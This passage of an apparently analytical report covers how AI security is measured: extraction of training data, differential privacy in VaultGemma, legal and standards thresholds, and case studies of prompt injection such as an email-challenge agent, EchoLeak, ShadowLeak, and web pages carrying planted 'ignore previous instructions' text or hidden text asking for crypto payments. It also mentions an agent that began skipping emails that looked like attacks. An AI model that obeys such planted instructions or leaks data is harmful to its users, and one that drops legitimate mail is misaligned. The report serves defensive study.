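A more visible leak occurs when a model reproduces its training text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the standard test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether the next 50 tokens it generates match the rest exactly. The extraction rate is the share of tested passages that match.

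A model can reveal that a text was in its training data without revealing the text itself. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues scored as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. But extracting even the easiest of these texts with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

A low average extraction rate can also coexist with the loss of an entire work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books from four commercial models. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. For the first Harry Potter book, the shares recovered were:

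| Model | Share of the book | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and each result comes from a single run. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old. Bestsellers are also public and widely quoted on the web, so the results are weak evidence of how much could be recovered from a private letter that appears once in the training data.

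### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model and the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) give its privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. An attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can therefore identify at most about 0.74% of the training set's members.

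A "member" here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. A person whose data fills ten sequences therefore has much weaker protection than ε = 2 suggests.

The researchers ran the standard extraction test on VaultGemma with about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. The earlier Gemma models they compared it with, which were trained without differential privacy, had all reproduced some of their training text.

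VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and closer to GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

Some of the difference comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older data and training recipe, not from privacy. But a large loss on trivia is expected from the privacy guarantee, because the training process suppresses rare facts whether they are public or private. VaultGemma also makes more factual errors in free-form text. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a factual accuracy score of 39.5% for VaultGemma on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma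 3 1B.

An option that takes less computation is to start with an ordinary model and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on sensitive data. Google has done this with models of several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software Google used. The maker of the email assistant could protect its customers' emails this way, but the guarantee would not cover anything the original model had memorised from the web.

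### A secret in many documents

Differential privacy protects a secret that appears in one record much better than a secret that appears in many. Removing one copy can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε, so removing k copies can change it by at most e^(kε). With VaultGemma's ε of 2, four copies have the same protection as a single record at ε = 8. For the random nine-digit number, seven copies raise the highest possible chance of a correct guess to about 0.1%, and ten raise it to about half. With eleven copies, the guarantee no longer limits that chance.

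In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

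This is consistent with both Google's result of zero and the proof. Google sampled its passages uniformly, so most of them probably appeared only once, while Diwan and colleagues looked for the cases that the guarantee covers least. They could not confirm that their passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and a good model can complete some predictable text that it never trained on. But in one case VaultGemma produced the second half of a cryptographic hash, which could hardly have happened by chance.

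The researchers also sent 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names, and two of the answers matched real people. This is weak evidence of a leak, because the details were public and the same test was not run on the models trained without differential privacy.

Developers can reduce the problem by removing duplicate documents before training, though this misses secrets repeated in different words. They can also choose a larger unit of protection. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, recommend protecting all of a user's data together when it is clear which data belongs to whom. That would cover a password that one employee mentioned in 50 emails, but not a rumour about Anna that 50 colleagues each mentioned once, because the unit is the person who wrote the data, not the person it describes. An auditor can measure leakage in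 such cases by planting the same canary several times, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for secrets that small groups share.

### Facts about people outside the data

A model can reveal something about a person whose data it was not trained on. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients, and the model learns that nearly everyone who takes two particular medicines together has a certain illness. Anna was never a patient there, but her employer knows she takes both medicines and enters this into the model. The model correctly predicts that she very likely has the illness.

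No measure of training-data confidentiality counts this as a leak. A perfect membership test would show that Anna was not in the data. Differential privacy compares the results of training with and without a person's record, and Anna had no record to remove. Even if she had been one of the 10,000, the model would have learned the same pattern from the other 9,999, so differential privacy would still allow the same answer.

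This definition is defensible because a medical model that revealed no general patterns would be useless, and a rule against such inferences would forbid most medical research. But Anna cares that her employer found out, however it happened. Protecting her requires restricting who may use the model and for what, which no value of ε can do.

A model's owner can separately test how much the model helps someone infer private facts about people outside the training data. Suppose an investigator who knows only which medicines people take correctly guesses whether they have a particular illness for 60 of 100 such people, and for 85 of 100 with the model's help. The model has improved the guesses by 25 percentage points without revealing anything about a training record.

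## Security requirements in law, standards and company policy

A security requirement sets the acceptable attack success rate before testing. Without one, there is no basis for judging whether a rate of 3% is good or bad. A checkable requirement specifies a threshold, a confidence level, the type of attacker and a rule for retesting. Laws and standards for AI mostly name the attacks and leave the threshold to the company.

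### A requirement for the email assistant

The first target for the email assistant let a stranger succeed on at most 5 of 500 attack goals. That is an observed rate of 1%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 2.1%. A stricter and more complete requirement might read:

1. The attacker is a stranger who can only send the user email, has read the assistant's hidden instructions, and may revise each attack up to 100 times after seeing how the assistant reacted.
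2. This attacker gets the assistant to send a message that the user did not ask for on at most 1% of attack goals.
3. An independent team shows this with 95% confidence, on goals that the company has not seen.
4. In the same test, the assistant carries out at least 95% of legitimate requests.
5. The team repeats the test after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and at least every six months.

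The team needs 299 independent goals and no success on any of them, according to the formula for zero successes, and this takes nearly 30,000 attempts. Even an assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow a few successes and still reject bad systems as reliably.

| Goals tested | Successes allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
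|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 5% | 57% | Over 99% |

To pass the test reliably, a developer has to build a system far better than the limit, but a larger test reduces the margin needed.

The 5% chance of wrongly passing applies to a single test. If the company could take the 299-goal test ten times with fresh goals and report only the best result, an assistant just over the limit would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The retesting rule should therefore require the company to report every test. Retesting after updates matters because a newer version can be weaker, as Fable 5.1 was against persuasion.

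### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 is the main security provision of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It covers high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants but probably not an ordinary email assistant. The binding text, published online by the European Commission as *Article 15*, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

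The article gives no figures for any of these attacks. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but that paragraph does not mention cybersecurity. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity to which they tested the system, but it sets no minimum level or test method. A provider could meet this requirement by reporting a result against weak attacks.

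The requirement that systems resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities also leaves a gap. It covers a stranger who plants instructions in an email, but a paying customer who jailbreaks a model is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party.

Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. They find shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those used in machine-learning research. The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity has practical consequences, because a researcher would call resistance to adversarial examples robustness, while the Act puts it under cybersecurity, which the wording of its paragraph on benchmarks does not cover.

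Article 15 does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including cybersecurity requirements*. It postponed the date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

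### The missing European standards

The EU expects technical standards to explain what "appropriate" means. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A threshold in such a standard would therefore carry almost as much weight as one in the law.

The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard.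 It covers how a company organises its work, so it does not add detail to the security provisions.

The standard for those provisions, prEN 18282, is still a draft, published as CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It covers attacks that Article 15 does not name. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and its definition of data poisoning includes poisoned documents that a system retrieves while in use. But its definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation", which suits images much better than text.

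The draft is intended to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a security measure is adequate. Its chapter on testing covers what the attacker knows, which events trigger a test, and acceptance criteria, which are most of the parts of a complete requirement. But the acceptance criteria take up less than a page, which leaves little room for separate thresholds for each attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may also use another measure instead, as long as they justify the choice in their technical documentation.

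Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided they could skip the formal vote on a standard after a positive consultation and deal with the comments in its next version. A weak test could then gain legal force before anyone had acted on objections to it. In November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

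### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run and document adversarial tests and to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold does not measure whether the protection is adequate.

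A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. Signatories agree to specify which attackers their security measures should stop, much as RAND's levels do, and to describe the measures. Other parts of the code concern management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of these, Commitment 8, under which a developer assigns responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. An inspector can check whether someone holds each post and has enough staff, money and computing power, but a developer could meet these requirements and still release a model that anyone can jailbreak.

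The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it creates no presumption that a developer complies. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission has begun to enforce the existing rules, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

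### ETSI and ISO standards

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has already completed a security standard outside this process. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles, from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements an organisation must meet to conform and "should" for recommendations.

| Provision of EN 304 223 | Force |
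|---|---|
| Test every model and system before release | Shall |
| Publish hashes of model components shared with others | Shall |
| Document where public training data came from | Shall |
| Limit attacks made through a customer interface, for example by restricting the rate of queries | Shall |
| Use independent security testers | Should |
| Retest after a major update, as for a new model | Should |

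A company can therefore conform to the standard even if only its own staff run the tests and they don't repeat them after a major update. The standard also requires that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it doesn't specify an attacker or a threshold, so the requirement is either impossible to meet or left to the company to interpret. Operators choose their protections based partly on cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". The standard is more useful for data integrity, where it is possible to check whether hashes and records of sources exist.

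ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) provides a framework for assessing AI systems repeatedly instead of once. According to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*, the framework is meant to support compliance with the AI Act, especially for systems that change over time.

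The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals more directly with the mathematics of robustness. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess a neural network. Its second explains how to use formal methods, which can prove, for example, that an answer stays stable within a given range of inputs. GuardAI's *D5.4 Review of EU and international standards* (2026), from a European project on safety-critical AI, selected these two parts for close analysis as directly applicable to such systems. The series helps a tester carry out and describe an assessment, but the system's owner still has to choose the radius of the allowed changes and the share of inputs that must be robust. A certificate for a tiny radius is easy to obtain.

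### Risk tolerance and disclosure in the United States

In its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST helps organisations rank risks but does not set a threshold for how much risk they should tolerate, on the grounds that this depends on the application, the organisation and the law. This position is reasonable because a 1% success rate might be acceptable for an attack that makes a shop's chatbot swear, but not for one that makes a hospital's system send out patient files. A technical agency also has no special authority to decide what harm people should accept.

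But the choice can then fall to a company that bears only part of the harm. If an attacker makes the email assistant forward a private message, the person who wrote the message is also harmed, even though they never agreed to the company's risk tolerance.

Some American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical incidents within 15 days and to publish safety frameworks, which must cover how they secure unreleased model weights. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent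 audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

None of the three laws sets a maximum attack success rate. They make it easier to hold a developer to its own promises, so a cautious developer has little reason to make precise ones.

### Developers' thresholds and the severity of jailbreaks

Developers' own policies usually list dangerous abilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and commit the developer to stronger safeguards once a model has them. For example, Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a RAND security level for many of the abilities it lists. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability. These thresholds determine when a safeguard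 is necessary, but deciding whether it is strong enough requires a separate judgement. Anthropic's claim about protection against weight theft specifies which attackers it covers but gives no success rate.

The lack of an agreed threshold had serious consequences in June 2026. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within days of its release and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. Anthropic said afterwards that the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks. It is now developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026).

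The draft by Anthropic, published when the model returned, grades jailbreaks for cyberattacks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on four scores:

1. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
2. Breadth measures how many different targets or tasks it works on.
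3. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a grade that assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it for a narrow jailbreak that reveals one critical flaw in widely used software, or for one that will take a long time to fix.

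Capability gain depends on the tools available at the time. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

This makes sense for a single jailbreak, since blocking what everyone can already do protects nobody. But it can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new model finds slightly harder flaws than the last, each jailbreak provides only a small gain over existing tools. After ten such releases, attackers could be far more capable even though no single jailbreak received a high grade. A developer could detect this by also scoring each jailbreak against the tools available on a fixed date.

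A jailbreak's grade can also change while the model stays the same. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, and publishing it raises that score to the maximum. The grade therefore describes the current danger of one jailbreak, and a tester cannot use it in place of a success rate to compare the security of two models. The grade would become part of a requirement if a company or regulator attached a consequence to it, such as a deadline for fixing any jailbreak graded CJS-3.

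Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in three systems for assessing ordinary software flaws. CVSS scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, but severity alone is a poor predictor of whether attackers will exploit the flaw soon. EPSS, one of the two later systems, estimates the probability that they will exploit it within the next 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need good records of which ones attackers use.

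### The debate over numerical thresholds

The main arguments for numerical thresholds are that they make products easier to compare and companies easier to hold accountable. Under a duty to reach "an appropriate level", a company whose assistant resists 99% of attacks and one whose assistant resists 60% can both claim to comply, and a regulator who disagrees has to argue about what "appropriate" means. With a number and a prescribed test, buyers can compare the two products, and the regulator can prove that a product falls short.

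One objection is that developers will tune their systems to the test. If the 299 goals are public, a company can train its assistant to refuse those and pass, even if attacks still succeed 20% of the time on other goals. Keeping the goals secret makes this harder, which is why MLCommons hides its attacks. But if the tester sends the goals to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. To address this, the tester can use each set of goals only once or run the model on independent hardware. Another drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the quality of the goals.

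Attacks also go out of date much faster than laws. The US hijacking tests showed that a model that resists most older attacks can be easy to hijack with new ones. A law can stay current by fixing the threshold and leaving the attacks to a body that updates them every year. A system might then pass one year and fail the next without having changed. That is the correct result if attackers have improved, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. Running the old and new tests on the same systems would show how much harder the new test is.

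False assurance is harder to fix. Suppose an assistant is exactly at the limit, so that an attacker can reach 1% of goals within 100 attempts each. An attacker who tries 300 different goals has a 95% chance of reaching at least one, and one may be enough if the same attack works on every customer's assistant. The test also doesn't measure how often an attacker with 1,000 attempts per goal would succeed, or whether the goals that attackers reach are the most harmful ones. Separate limits for the most harmful goals would help, but each limit would need its own set of 299 test goals.

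Independent testers, the usual remedy for weak tests, may lack skill, and a company that chooses its own tester has a reason to choose a poor one. A regulator could assign the testers instead, and could require them to show their skill by first attacking an undefended system. It could then disregard results from any tester who failed to break that system at least half the time. This rule would have excluded the fixed test of GPT-5 Mini by Nasr and colleagues, in which no attack succeeded even without a defence.

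These objections are stronger for some security goals than for others. A limit on ε is a sound requirement for protecting private training data, because it rests on a proof that does not go out of date. Passing a test for jailbreaks or prompt injection is only moderate evidence of security against them.

A middle course would be to require developers to publish their results on a common, regularly renewed test without setting a pass mark. Buyers could compare products, and developers would still have a reason to improve beyond what would have been the pass mark. This would help less with people who never chose the product, such as those who write to someone with an insecure email assistant, because they cannot protect themselves by comparing scores. The case for a legal minimum is strongest where these people bear most of the harm.

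## Measured success rates and attacks on deployed systems

A success rate is only one of three numbers that determine how much harm attackers do. The others are incidence, which is how often they try, and the harm that each success causes. For one kind of attack over a given period,

expected harm = number of attempts × success rate × average harm per success.

In an invented example, criminals send a million hostile emails to users of an email assistant, while a few specialists attack another company's payments agent.

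| | Email assistant | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Compromises | 1,000 | 5 |
| Average harm per compromise | £200 | £100,000 |
| Total harm | £200,000 | £500,000 |

The attack success rate is 500 times as high for the payments agent as for the email assistant, although the email assistant has 200 times as many compromises. The payments agent still accounts for more of the harm, so neither the success rate nor the number of compromises reliably indicates total harm.

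The three numbers also affect one another. If an attempt costs £1 and a success is worth £300 to the attacker, a success rate of 1% yields an average profit of £2 per attempt, while a rate of 0.1% yields an average loss of 70p. A defence that lowers the rate from 1% to 0.1% might therefore stop the attacks altogether. But if an attempt costs almost nothing, as with email, the attacker can make ten times as many attempts and compromise as many users as before.

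### The email challenge of 2026

In February 2026 the developer Fernando Irarrázaval posted an AI agent's email address on Hacker News and challenged readers to make the agent reveal a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short set of instructions not to reveal credentials or obey commands in emails. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails within three days. By June, 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts and none had obtained the secret, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026).

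Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, or up to 500 compromises per million hostile emails. The attempts were not fully independent, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Counting each person as one trial raises the bound to 0.15%.

Conditions also favoured the agent. Most people tried once and did not build on a reply, and Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker who has 20 exchanges with the agent more dangerous. After about 500 emails, the agent wrote in its memory that it was probably facing a "coordinated security exercise". An assistant that receives one hostile email among hundreds of ordinary ones would not have this warning. The agent also began to skip emails that looked like attacks, which could make an ordinary user miss legitimate mail.

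Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against building any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. The same model, Opus 4.6, did far worse in the computer-use test described earlier, where an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios.

### Why laboratory rates err in both directions

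Laboratory tests can overstate the danger because testers often start with knowledge or access that a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants in the Gray Swan competitions, for instance, knew which action to aim for. Researchers have reported success rates above 95% against image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial cloud services, found them less effective, and attributed the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier research.

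Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could access in one of their projects. They compared the answers with researchers' usual assumptions about six kinds of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference (deducing sensitive properties of the training data). Every kind was possible in some projects, but researchers typically assumed that the attacker could alter more of the training data, or send more queries, than most companies would allow. Many projects gave outsiders no access to the model, so even a 90% success rate in the laboratory would not show that an attack relying on queries could work against them.

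The criticism of poisoning research is less convincing for language models. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the data, which is less than most published attacks needed. But 1% of a billion-document training set is ten million documents, and 250 were enough to plant a simple backdoor in the experiment described earlier.

Laboratory rates can also understate the danger, because testers usually attack the model, while real attackers can target any part of the product. Suppose an attack on a company's assistant has a 1% chance of success, a fake login page sent to an employee 5%, and an attack on an outdated plug-in 10%. An attacker who needs only one to succeed will start with the plug-in. One who tries all three will succeed about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90), so the company's risk is much higher than the 1% measured for the assistant,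 even though that measurement is correct.

A product can be much safer or much more dangerous than the model inside it. Independent defences that an attack must pass in turn make the product safer, as with RAND's layers of security around model weights.

Even when testers attack a whole product, the result depends on which attacks they try. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts against Anthropic's coding agent succeeded in a 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned. But a researcher then succeeded in most of 15 tries, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

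### OWASP's ranking and the incident record

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a widely used list of the ten greatest security risks in applications built on language models. The August 2026 edition again ranks prompt injection first. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had been based only on recorded incidents, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

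The OWASP LLM Top 10 ranking gives a 75% weight to a vote among practitioners and 25% to a collection of incidents, as the security vendor Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. Practitioners ranked misinformation, meaning wrong output that people or other programs act on, near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data.

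OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard against it and so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This may be true, but the count cannot confirm it, because it would also be low if hardly anyone had attacked. Comparing similar products with and without these defences could test the explanation. If it is correct, the products without them should suffer many more successful injections.

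The count is also hard to interpret. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) describes its sources as "real-world AI security incidents", but a vulnerability database normally has one entry per flaw, regardless of how often attackers have used it, if at all. An entry may also name the result of an attack rather than its method. If planted text makes an agent delete files, one analyst might record a prompt injection and another "excessive agency". This is OWASP's term for giving a model too much power to act, and it is now third on the list.

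### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Both difficulties arise with EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), probably the best-known prompt injection flaw. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. The firm Aim Security discovered that an email from a stranger could make the assistant leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything.

Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how many took place. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers. The official records describe it as an information-disclosure flaw, so a count of injection flaws based on those descriptions could miss it.

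The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the exploit of the same name as the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. The known exploit was a demonstration by researchers, so it is good evidence that a widely used assistant was vulnerable, but no evidence that criminals were attacking it.

Researchers demonstrated a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. They reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August, again with no known victims. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Victims would have had little chance of noticing the theft, which makes the absence of known victims weaker evidence of safety.

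### Planted instructions on the open web

Incident records start with successful attacks or known flaws, but researchers can also search for attempted attacks. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. After discarding tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they were left with 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

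Website operators had planted 80.6% of these instructions on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that others had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. The researchers then added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. They sorted the instructions by apparent purpose, and some had more than one purpose.

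| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these site owners seem to be defending themselves against automated visitors rather than robbing those visitors' users. Khodayari and colleagues also tested the planted text on 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models followed it in up to 8% of trials when given a page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Even at 8%, only about one random page in 1.5 million would both contain such an instruction and get a model to follow it.

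Both factors in that estimate could be too low for a determined attacker. The search could find only instructions that used one of the listed phrases, which someone trying to steal data has good reason to avoid. Attackers can also place their text where a particular agent is sure to read it. They would also test their instructions on the models they hoped to influence, which most of the site owners had probably never done.

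Later reports suggest that more harmful attempts are appearing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools that could make such attacks much easier to attempt.

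Legitimate companies can also plant instructions that seek private data. Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse. It has agreed to stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A count of websites weights a large company the same as a personal blog, although far more agents may encounter the company's prompts.

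### How attackers evade deployed classifiers

Research on classifiers has a longer history, and its mismatch with real attacks is clearer. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

The researchers then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers closely examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades and still worked against the detector.

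This sample would miss some sophisticated attacks because it contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. An attack that maximises the model's error can make it confidently wrong, and the company would then have had no reason to send the page to an expert. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A study of Facebook's spam detection shows one reason why attackers might not bother to attack the machine-learning models. The system has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers are designed to block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision combines several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change to a message helped.

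Human skill can also replace computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal who pays for working hours might prefer the faster team, even though it needed nearly twice as many queries.

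*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect intruders on a network. Outsiders can neither see such a model's gradients nor query it, so the most practical attack is to make simple changes blindly. But an attacker who can observe a model's answers can search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the most effective ones. Attackers may therefore be optimising their attacks even though the record contains no gradient attacks.

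### The 2022 survey of practitioners

People who run AI systems may know of attacks that never reach a public database. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen someone circumvent an AI-based system at work. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes.

Only five of the 24, or 3.6% of the full sample, described attacks on machine learning. Three of these were evasion attacks and two were poisoning attacks. Six others described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The remaining nine gave too little detail to classify.

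Even the five cases are doubtful. Two were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents were not sure that anyone had caused them on purpose. The most detailed report of poisoning involved workers at a partner company who labelled training data and delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would take their jobs.

With five cases in 139, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 8% from sampling error alone. Respondents were also recruited through personal contacts and online communities, so they may not be typical of the industry. The survey measures how many practitioners had noticed an attack, not how many attacks occurred or what share succeeded. It also predates the widespread use of language-model agents.

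### Why there are few recorded incidents

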